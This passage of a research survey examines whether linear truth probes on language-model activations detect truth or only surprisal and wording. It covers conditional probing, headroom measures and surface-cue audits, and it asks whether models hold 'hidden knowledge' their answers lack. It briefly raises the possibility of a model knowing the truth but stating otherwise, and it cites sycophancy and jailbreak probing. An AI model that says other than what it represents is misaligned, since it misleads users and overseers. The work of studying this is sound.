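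The test can also fail because truth and surprisal are too closely related. On Marks and Tegmark's affirmative Spanish translations, surprisal alone separates true from false statements almost perfectly, so nearly every band would contain only true or only false statements. Shuffling labels within bands would then change almost nothing, and every accurate probe would have a selectivity near zero. That result couldn't show whether a probe reads truth or surprisal.

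When the activations carry information about truth beyond surprisal, the difference can overstate how much they add. In the example, 12% of the labels go against the majority in their band. A flexible probe may memorise these exceptions during training and score below 0.88 on new statements. The test still shows whether the probe uses anything beyond surprisal. If the activations carried no other information about truth, the exceptions among the real labels would be just as unpredictable, and the probe would do equally badly on both sets.

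Finally, the bands control only for the score used to make them. A probe that reads the surprisal of the answer could beat a control banded by mean surprisal, so one would have to repeat the test with several scores. Wording can also help a probe within a band. For example, a probe could beat the control by memorising the values that recur in Servedio and colleagues' matched falsehoods, without reading either surprisal or truth.

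## How do you measure what a probe adds to wording and surprisal?

Shuffling labels within bands tests whether a probe uses anything beyond surprisal, but it can overstate how much. A more direct method is to give a classifier surprisal as an input and measure how much its predictions improve when it also gets the activations. The same method works for wording, but it needs a definition of information under which activations can add something to the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues showed that, in the standard sense, activations can't contain information about truth that the sentence lacks.

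### Information that a classifier can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to an observer with limited abilities. In the standard theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about its topic as the plain text, because an observer with unlimited computation could decrypt it. But an observer who can't decrypt the message can guess its topic more easily from the plain text.

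They describe the observer by a family $\mathcal{V}$ of classifiers, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about a label $Y$ after seeing an input $X$ is the lowest average loss that any classifier in the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that classifier $f$ gives to the correct label $y$ after seeing $x$. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with having no input, written $\varnothing$:

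$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If half the statements are true, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A linear probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits then extracts 0.7 bits of usable information.

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information, and activations again have no advantage over the sentence. If $\mathcal{V}$ is restricted, computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message makes its information usable, and a language model may do the same for a sentence. A linear classifier given only the letters of "Lyon is a city in France" has little chance of telling whether the sentence is true, while one given the activations may be right nearly every time.

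### Adding activations to a baseline

Researchers usually compare a probe with a baseline by subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) showed how this can mislead. If activations encode a word's part of speech only when it differs from the word's usual one, a probe on them would score below a baseline that looks up each word's usual part of speech, because such cases are rare. Subtraction then gives a negative result, even though the activations contain exactly the information the baseline lacks.

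Their solution trains one classifier on the baseline $B$ and another on the baseline together with the activations $h$:

$$\text{conditional gain} = \mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

$\mathrm{Perf}$ is performance on test data, and the zeros are a placeholder for the missing activations. When performance is the negative average loss, the gain estimates conditional usable information. This is the uncertainty about the label that remains when a classifier is given only the baseline, minus the uncertainty that remains when it also has the activations.

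Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo, using its context-free word vectors as the baseline. By subtraction, the first contextual layer added 0.20 bits about parts of speech and the second added 0.16. By the conditional method, they added 0.22 and 0.20 bits. The gap between the layers fell from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of the second layer's apparent shortfall came from information about word identity that the baseline already supplied.

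For a truth probe, $B$ would contain several surprisal scores for each statement, for the same reason that the test with bands needs several.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 0.03 means little if the baseline scored 0.60 and a great deal if it scored 0.96. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore puts each probe score on a scale between two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from restricted information $O$, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input $I$. For a numerical target $T$, these are

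$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

The headroom is $\Delta = \rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2$. If a probe on the activations explains a share $R_H^2$ of the variance, it recovers this fraction of the headroom:

$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\Delta}$$

One of Garg's examples uses published probes that predict the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations. For places around the world, the largest model's probe had an $R^2$ of 0.91, while predictions from character sequences in the names alone reached 0.61. The probe therefore recovered 77% of the headroom between the names' score and the ceiling of 1. For places in New York City, the probe reached 0.36 and the names 0.33, so the probe recovered only 4% of the headroom.

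Headroom also helps explain why a gain changes. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on data that revealed less about the target. The headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33, and the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The share recovered stayed at about 0.95, so the smaller gain doesn't indicate a failure of the model.

When a probe predicts truth, Garg uses accuracy instead of $R^2$ and sets the ceiling to 1, because a statement and the state of the world together determine whether the statement is true. But no model knows every fact, so a low share of the headroom on obscure statements may only mean that the model never learned those facts.

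### One example, both methods

We can extend the example from the previous section to compare the two methods. Surprisal alone classifies 1,000 statements with an accuracy of 0.88, so the floor is 0.88 and the headroom is 0.12. Suppose the activations may also contain a truth signal that is right for 85% of statements at every level of surprisal. The last column shows the conditional gain divided by the headroom, a variant that Garg also defines.

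| What the activations contain | Probe alone | Probe minus floor | $U_H$ | Probe with surprisal added | Conditional gain | Gain / headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal only | 0.880 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.880 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Truth signal only | 0.850 | −0.030 | −0.25 | 0.915 | 0.035 | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.915 | 0.035 | 0.29 | 0.915 | 0.035 | 0.29 |

The classifier scores 0.915 by using the more reliable source in each band. In the two extreme bands, surprisal alone scores 0.98, so the signal should not override it. In the two middle bands, surprisal alone scores only 0.78, so the classifier follows the signal and scores 0.85.

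The methods disagree on the second row. Comparing the probe with the floor suggests that the activations are worse than useless, while the conditional gain correctly detects the signal. Surprisal leaves 0.45 bits of uncertainty about each label, and adding the signal reduces this to 0.30. In theory, $U_H$ can understate what the activations add but never overstate it, so it is the safer but less sensitive measure when the two differ.

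### How far wording alone gets

Garg also computed floors for Marks and Tegmark's datasets. Garg trained several kinds of classifier using only counts of short word and character sequences in each statement, with rarer sequences weighted more heavily, and chose among the classifiers on held-out training data. Guessing scores about 0.5 on every dataset.

| Dataset | Wording floor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
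| Cities | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 |
| Negated cities | 0.45 | 0.39–0.50 |
| Companies | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 |
| Spanish translations | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 |
| Negated translations | 0.49 | 0.38–0.62 |
| Common claims | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 |
| "Smaller than" | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 |
| "Larger than" | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |

Most floors are near 0.5, but the floor for number comparisons is higher because their wording nearly determines the answer. A statement that begins with "ninety is larger than" is usually true, and one that contains "is larger than ninety" is usually false. We therefore learn very little from a probe that scores 0.99 on new statements of this kind.

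Training on one dataset and testing on another is more informative, since wording cues rarely carry over. For these tests, Garg trained the floor on the same source data as the probe. The probe accuracies are the published figures for LLaMA-2.

| Training data | Test data | Wording floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
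| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The probes clearly beat the floor in the first two rows. In the last two, the wording cues reverse between training and test, which pushes the floor below chance, so $U_H$ no longer makes sense. On negated cities, the 13B probe beats both the floor and chance, but the 70B probe scores 0.37, about what wording predicts. On "smaller than", the 70B probe scores 0.55, close to chance.

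None of these floors is a surprisal baseline. The classifier is trained only on the probe's training statements, not on the language model's training text. It can't match an unfamiliar city to its country, so its accuracy on cities is 0.46. LLaMA-2-70B's log-probabilities separate the same kind of statement almost perfectly, with an AUC of roughly 0.99. For the affirmative Spanish translations, the probes recover 94% of the headroom above wording, but a surprisal baseline would leave almost no headroom.

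The result on negated translations is harder to explain by surprisal, because the false statements there are more probable than the true ones. But a baseline with two inputs, surprisal and the presence of "not", might still match it. The two city datasets are enough for a classifier to learn that low surprisal means true without "not" and false with it. A linear classifier can't learn this rule, because the effect of surprisal has to change sign, but a small decision tree can. A surprisal baseline should therefore use a flexible classifier, even if the probe is linear.

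### Audits of surface cues

In some datasets, a classifier can often tell correct answers from incorrect ones without reading the question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of TruthfulQA that has 790 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. It computed six features from the answer alone: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, their average length and how varied the words are. A logistic regression on these features classified answers with an accuracy of 0.689 and an AUC of 0.715.

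Removing the count of negations lowered AUC the most, to 0.641, while removing any other single feature lowered it by at most 0.025. Namjoo and colleagues caution that relying on negation is partly legitimate, because the right answer to a question about a misconception is often "no".

The same audit, run on 13 other benchmarks, gave an AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones. The AUC was that high largely because the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so a hallucination probe that scores 0.97 there might be measuring length. At the other extreme, the audit's AUC was 0.509 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

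The cleaning method repeatedly removes the pair whose differences most reinforce the overall pattern and refits the classifier after each removal. Once the AUC is low enough, the method restores any pair that doesn't raise the AUC again. This reduced TruthfulQA to 476 pairs with an AUC of 0.528. The method removes only the cues on its list, which doesn't include surprisal.

Text-only classifiers have given mixed results for other properties. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking, but only 0.83 for sentiment, compared with 0.97 for the activations. For sycophancy, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that activation probes beat word statistics by only 0.01 to 0.08. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used a harder test, in which probes had to identify the capabilities a query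 requires despite its misleading wording. The probes scored 79%, while three text-only classifiers scored about 62%.

Labels taken from a model's own activations need this control too. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which models predicted how strongly their activations favoured a remembered answer, such as Paris, over a false one given in the prompt, such as Rome. The models saw 30 labelled examples and chose among three levels. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3-27B 48%, which the original researchers took as evidence that the models could monitor their own beliefs.

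A label derived from a model's activations can still be predictable from the input. Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers using only the initial word vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers scored 50% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. In a related experiment on sentences about ethics, they shuffled the labels before fitting the probe that defined the internal state. The model's score for predicting that state then fell close to the score from always guessing the most common label.

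The word vectors are a stronger baseline than Garg's counts because the model learned them from its training text. They may reflect how common a name is, which Singh and colleagues suggest could explain the result.

### A precedent from grammar

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, 2026) made almost exactly the comparison that truth probes need. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They trained linear probes on the activations of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters to separate the originals from the damaged copies. They then tested the probes on sentences that linguists had written or selected, and compared the probes' performance with that of log-probability per token, which ranks sentences the same way as mean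 surprisal.

These are the 95% intervals for Llama-3.1-8B. BLiMP consists of matched pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", so it allows two measures.

| Test | Log-probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, correct sentence scores higher within its pair | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 |
| BLiMP, AUC over all sentences | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
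| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |

Log-probability does much better when comparing sentences within a pair, because the effects of length and vocabulary nearly cancel out. When comparing sentences of different kinds, it does only a little better than guessing, and the probe's advantage grows.

A higher score alone could just mean that the probe is better at detecting strange text. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested it on pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe did worse than log-probability on these pairs. This reversal is hard to explain if both scores measure the same thing with different amounts of noise.

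The rank correlation between probe scores and log-probability was positive but modest, at 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP and 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA. Adding log-probability as an input did not consistently improve the probe. A separate linear probe, trained to predict a sentence's log-probability from its last token, had an $R^2$ of 0.51 to 0.68.

The last result confirms that activations contain a good deal of information about surprisal, as the rival explanation for truth probes assumes. It also explains why adding surprisal as an input helped so little, since the probe could already get most of that information from the activations. But the dispute over truth is about what the activations add to surprisal. Conditional probing measures that, while this check measures what surprisal adds to the activations.

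Truth will be a harder case than grammar. A grammatical error like "itself" breaks a rule that holds whatever the sentence is about, so a model can detect the error without any information about cats. No such rule gives the capital of Australia. The information a model needs to detect that "Sydney" is false also affects the probability it assigns to "Sydney".

### When subtracting surprisal removes knowledge

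This last point is a problem for every method in this section. A surprisal baseline treats surprisal as something to control for, but a model may assign high surprisal to "Paris is in Germany" because it has learned that Paris is in France. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* relies on this link when it uses surprisal to study indirectly what models represent.

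Two causal diagrams show the difference. In both, an arrow means "affects".

- **Surprisal as a confounder:** random substitution → false label, and random substitution → odd wording → surprisal → probe score.
- **Surprisal as a consequence of knowledge:** falsehood → conflict with a fact the model has learned → probe score, and the same conflict → surprisal.

In the first diagram, the label and the probe score are related only because random substitution affects both. Comparing statements with equal surprisal removes this relationship. If the probe then adds nothing, that result is correct, because the probe was detecting strange sentences like the one about the flying zebra.

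In the second diagram, the probe correctly detects a statement's conflict with the model's knowledge, and that conflict also affects surprisal. Statements with equal surprisal will therefore tend to conflict with the model's knowledge to a similar degree, so holding surprisal fixed removes much of what the probe was supposed to detect. Similarly, a doctor who compared only patients with equal fevers would underrate a good test for flu.

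Statisticians call this over-control or overadjustment. *Not always towards the null* describes the standard case, in which a researcher adjusts for a step on the path from cause to effect, which blocks part of that path. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) adds the case of adjusting for something that such a step causes. The second diagram shows this latter case, with the conflict as the step and surprisal as its effect.

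Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial language is an extreme example, because their model detected false statements by a mismatch that also made those statements surprising. The probe would add almost nothing once we condition on surprisal, even though the model had memorised every fact.

A conditional gain of zero is thus compatible with both diagrams, and more data will not show which is right. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper about software for causal analysis, gives an example in which an analyst adjusts for a suspected confounder and gets a precise estimate of zero. If the variable was a step on the causal path, the true effect is 10. Nothing in the data reveals the mistake, so the analyst has to know how the variables came about.

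A positive gain is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Surprisal has at least two causes, rare wording and conflict with known facts. Among statements with equal surprisal, those with rarer wording will tend to conflict less, so they will more often be true. In the earlier invented example, "Canberra" and "Sydney" had similar answer surprisals, but "Canberra" was much rarer. A probe that detected only word rarity would therefore improve the accuracy of a baseline of answer surprisal without detecting truth. The baseline also needs a measure of word rarity, such as the answer's surprisal after the stub.

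### Baselines that leave the knowledge in

To subtract the part of surprisal that comes from wording, one can estimate it by computing surprisal with a weaker model that lacks the relevant facts. This model would also assign high surprisal to "flying" after "The zebra uses", but it should assign similar surprisal to "France" and "Germany" after "Paris is in".

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the weaker model's surprisal has an accuracy of 0.62 and the tested model's own surprisal has 0.88. Adding the activations raises both to 0.915, a gain of 0.295 over the weaker model's surprisal and 0.035 over the tested model's. The difference of 0.26 comes from what the tested model has learned about these statements, which could be facts or just better estimates of what people write. Reporting both gains shows how much the conclusion depends on which of these it is.

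If the weaker model has learned some of the facts, controlling for its surprisal will still remove some of the knowledge the probe is meant to detect. If it is too weak, it will miss ordinary patterns of wording, and these will be counted as part of what the probe adds. Facts that became known after the weaker model's training data ended are a good choice, because the model can be competent at English without having learned them. The cleanest comparison would be with a second copy of the tested model, trained on the same text without the relevant facts, but this would be expensive.

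Researchers can also remove the wording problem when they build the dataset. In the set "Paris is in France", "Berlin is in Germany", "Paris is in Germany" and "Berlin is in France", each city and each country appears once in a true statement and once in a false one. Rare names therefore can't predict the label, and researchers don't need to subtract their surprisal. The remaining difference in surprisal comes from how the names are paired. It could still reflect only how often "Paris" and "France" occur together, and choosing a different weaker model won't settle whether such an association counts as knowing where Paris is.

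## Does a probe find knowledge that the model's own answers lack?

Besides measuring a text's surprisal and wording, one can ask the model whether a statement is true and use its answer as another baseline for a probe. If the answers are as accurate as the probe, the probe has found nothing that the model doesn't already express. If the probe is more accurate, the model may have hidden knowledge, which is correct information that a probe can read from the activations but that the outputs lack.

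When Azaria and Mitchell put labelled examples in the prompt and asked OPT-6.7b to judge whether statements were true, its accuracy was 0.54. A score that low could mean that the model's outputs contain almost no information about truth, or that this was a poor way to read them. There are many other ways to read them, and the choice often determines whether the model appears to have hidden knowledge.

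### Six ways to read an answer

In this table, $q$ is a question and $a$ is a candidate answer.

| Baseline | What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | Lets the model write an answer and marks it | right or wrong |
| Answer probability | Computes $P(a \mid q)$, sometimes averaged over tokens | a probability |
| P(True) | Shows the model $q$ and $a$ and asks whether $a$ is correct | the probability of "True" |
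| Forced choice | Compares only two answer words, such as YES and NO | the more probable word |
| Logit margin | Subtracts the score for NO from the score for YES | a number |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model how confident it is | a number or phrase |

Ranking answers by probability is the same as ranking them by answer surprisal, so this baseline has the same weaknesses, and the same prior correction applies. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) proposed P(True), which avoids some of these weaknesses because the model only has to classify a rare name as a correct or incorrect answer, not generate it.

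The logit margin needs a little more explanation. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. The margin is

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}} = (u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}}) \cdot h_L$$

where $z$ is a logit, $h_L$ is the activation vector at the end of the last layer, and $u_{\text{YES}}$ and $u_{\text{NO}}$ are the weights the model uses to score the two words. If YES has a logit of 21.0 and NO has 18.2, the margin is 2.8, which makes YES about 16 times as probable as NO. A forced choice gives YES whenever the margin is above zero.

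The right-hand side of the formula has the same form as a linear probe, except that its weights come from the model's output layer instead of being fitted to labelled examples. Comparing a probe with the margin therefore shows whether the probe's weights, often applied to an earlier layer, separate true from false better than the weights the model uses to choose its answer.

These baselines are not interchangeable. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that six summaries of the token probabilities in an answer explained only 4.9% of the variance in the model's stated confidence. Ratings from one run explained 40% of the variance in another, so noise in the ratings can't fully account for the low figure.

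### The case for hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the claim a precise definition. They take a question with a set of correct and incorrect candidate answers, score every candidate, and count how often a correct one scores higher:

$$K_q = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

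$K_q$ is the AUC within a single question, except that ties count as failures. An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average $K_q$ than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

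| Candidate | Correct? | $P(a \mid q)$ | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

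The main experiment tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, added the reference answer if it was missing, and had another language model mark each answer. They trained a linear probe on questions that shared no people, products or other entities with the test questions.

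The probe ranked answers better than all three external scores (answer probability, its per-token average and P(True)) for every model and every type of question. Its average relative advantage over the best external score was 40%; for example, an increase in $K_q$ from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a 40% advantage. The advantage was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test with 200 sampled answers per question, it was 12.5% for Qwen3-32B.

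On 9% of the questions, a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest had a smaller practical benefit, raising average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable one. When the candidates always included the reference answer, the probe's top-ranked answer was correct 32.0% of the time.

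Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe in a way that could have made it measure surprisal. In each training pair, the model generated the correct answer by always taking the most likely next token and the wrong answer by random sampling, so the correct answer was usually the more probable one. But a probe that had learned only this difference in probability would rank answers the model never generates near the bottom, and this probe ranked some of them first. That is good evidence that it used something other than answer probability.

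It is weaker evidence that the model's outputs lack the information. The definition requires the probe to beat every external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tested three. Llama's gap is small only because these included P(True), which was the best of the three in every comparison. Without it, Llama would also have appeared to have a great deal of hidden knowledge. A fourth score might shrink the gaps for Gemma and Mistral in the same way.

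### Calibration as an explanation

Two years earlier, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, proposed a less dramatic reason why probes are more accurate than a model's own answers. They compared the two in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and factual claims (CREAK). The numbers are accuracies in percent.

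| Dataset | GPT-2 XL, answer | GPT-2 XL, probe | GPT-J, answer | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

If a model knew the truth but said something else, there should be many cases where the probe and the model's answer are both confident but disagree. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of such cases only in CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. In most disagreements, at least one of the two was uncertain.

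They concluded that the probe's advantage came largely from better calibration. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, but its answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. Better calibration can also raise accuracy on two-way questions, because it moves some wrongly confident answers across the 50% line.

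Two further results support this reading. In four of the six comparisons, a weighted average of the probe and the answer was more accurate than the probe alone, so the answers contained some information that the probe missed. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on labelled questions to give it the same advantage as the probe. Its answers were then more accurate than the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ.

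The CREAK result is still hard to interpret, because the models' answers there were barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per dataset and thought a better one would probably help. Accuracy alone can't show what went wrong, because a model gets 50% if it can't tell true claims from false ones, but also if it gives true claims higher scores and then answers "true" to everything.

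### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a clear example of the second kind. They gave models a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked for a one-word answer, YES or NO, on whether the conclusion followed. The arguments came from 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 subjects. Each of the 600 arguments appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a false conclusion that differed by one change in meaning.

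Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 items, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Swapping the order of the two options in the prompt made no difference. But a linear probe, tested only on logical structures not in its training data, had an AUC of 0.964. A researcher who compared only these two results would conclude that the model had a lot of hidden knowledge.

But the logit margin, which requires no training, had an AUC of 0.887. Valid conclusions usually had larger margins than foils. The model answered YES every time because every margin was above zero, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. So most of the information was in the model's output scores, and only the cutoff was wrong.

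Villuri and colleagues improved the answers by moving the cutoff. They fitted it on 29 of the structures, tested it on the remaining one, and rotated through all 30. The fitted value was about 2.93, so the margin of 2.8 in the earlier example would now count as NO. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Placing the cutoff at the median margin worked just as well, and it requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

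The table shows how the results changed with model size. The last row uses unrounded scores.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, accuracy | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| Forced choice, accuracy | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| Margin with fitted cutoff, accuracy | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.942 |
| Margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

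The 8B model's free answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because, in 113 of the 1,200 cases, its reply contained neither YES nor NO. Its forced choices, which can't fail in this way, were the most accurate of the three models'.

The gap between probe and margin shrinks from 0.076 to 0.008. For the largest model, the gap's confidence interval only just excludes zero, but the remaining difference is probably real. The probe was right in 63% of the 82 cases where the 4B model gave a wrong answer.

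Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as moving the cutoff. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%, while the AUC of the margin barely changed (0.880 to 0.893). This suggests the examples mostly stopped the model from favouring YES and did little to improve its logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, more than any cutoff on the original margin could achieve.

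The 0.6B model was already biased towards YES before the later stages of training, which reward models for answers that people like. When Villuri and colleagues tested the version from before those stages, its margins averaged 2.6 standard deviations above zero, and it answered YES nearly every time.

They also varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The other 30 combinations used arbitrary labels, such as B for a supported conclusion and A for an unsupported one. With such labels and one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means it ranked the items almost perfectly backwards, and changing the cutoff can't fix that. Someone who had tried only this prompt would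 have compared the probe's 0.989 with 0.03 and wrongly concluded that the model had a lot of hidden knowledge, when it answers 93% of the items correctly if asked for YES or NO.

A misplaced cutoff can explain why a model's answers look no better than chance, as in CREAK, but it can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, because $K_q$ depends only on how a score ranks the candidates, and moving a cutoff doesn't change the ranking. The tasks also differ. Villuri and colleagues' prompts contain all the premises the model needs, while Gekhman and colleagues' questions require it to recall obscure facts, such as a record label. A model may express the result of a short deduction more fully than a fact it only partly recalls.

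### Plausible conclusions and unfinished sentences

Some false conclusions sound odd even to a reader who hasn't seen the premises, so the probe's AUC of 0.964 may overstate how well it detected valid reasoning. To measure this effect, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input and probed the activations again.

| Type of foil | Premises included | Premises removed |
|---|---|---|
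| All foils | 0.962 | 0.817 |
| Role swaps | 0.915 | 0.592 |

About two thirds of the probe's lead over guessing therefore remains when the premises are removed. Substituting the premises of a different argument gave almost the same result, 0.828. Negated conclusions were the easiest to spot, with an AUC of 0.933 without any premises. Role-swap foils keep the same words but exchange who does what, so they sound about as natural as the true conclusion. The probe depended heavily on the premises for these foils, which is the best evidence in this task that the activations contain the result of a deduction.

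Plausibility also complicates the comparison with the margin. A trained probe will use any cue that predicts its labels, including how odd a sentence sounds, but the model's own output weights may not. Part of the 0.076 gap could therefore come from the probe's better use of that cue rather than from knowledge that the model's answers lack.

Villuri and colleagues removed this cue in a second task. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the candidate conclusion gives its final position. Every false position is the true end point of another path with the same number of steps, so the position alone can't be used to predict whether it is correct. A classifier given only the positions had an AUC of 0.500.

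Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so neither found much. On paths of two or three steps, the margin had 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is larger than the one on the logic task, and plausibility can't explain it. The 0.6B model's activations thus contain some information about the ant's position that its output scores don't reflect, though not enough for the probe to be reliable.

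In both tasks, the model's answer is a single word, but most claims about hidden knowledge come from experiments in which the model writes its own answer and the probe predicts whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues tried this too, asking models to write the conclusions themselves. They trained a classifier on ten features of the written answer, including its length, format and completeness, and tested it on new material.

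| How they labelled the answers | Ten text features, AUC | Probe, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of keywords | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Two language models as judges, strict (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Two language models as judges, lenient (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Adding the activations to the text features didn't help. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, and the text alone shows that such an answer is unfinished. The keyword labels added to this problem because keyword overlap depends on how an answer looks, so the probe could predict the labels without any information about correctness. Stricter marking cut the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%.

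A high probe score in such an experiment can't establish that the activations contain anything more when a model writes freely, though they still might. Incomplete sentences matter less in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment because the candidate answers are short names.

### Letters against full answers

Multiple-choice questions allow two quite different output baselines. Cloze scoring computes the probability of each option's text after the question and picks the most probable option. Lettered scoring lists all the options with letters in the prompt and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. This lets the model compare the options directly and avoids the effects of option length and rare words.

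In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested both on 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. They used three benchmarks of general and scientific knowledge (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU), for a total of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Their probe was the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers, estimated from 50 labelled questions. It was about as accurate as logistic regression.

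The probe was more accurate than cloze scoring in 34 of the 36 combinations, but less accurate than the best lettered baseline in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. More labelled data did not close this gap, which was still 8.2 to 12.8 points with 200 questions. The study would have been strong evidence for hidden knowledge if cloze scoring had been the only baseline, but the comparison with lettered scoring makes it evidence against hidden knowledge on these benchmarks.

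The two studies agree where their baselines are similar, though Gekhman and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite. Answer probability is essentially cloze scoring, and probes beat it in both studies. P(True) does better than answer probability, just as lettered scoring does better than cloze scoring, but a P(True) prompt includes only one candidate answer. Gemma gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a score of 0.980, and it might have chosen correctly between them if the prompt had included both.

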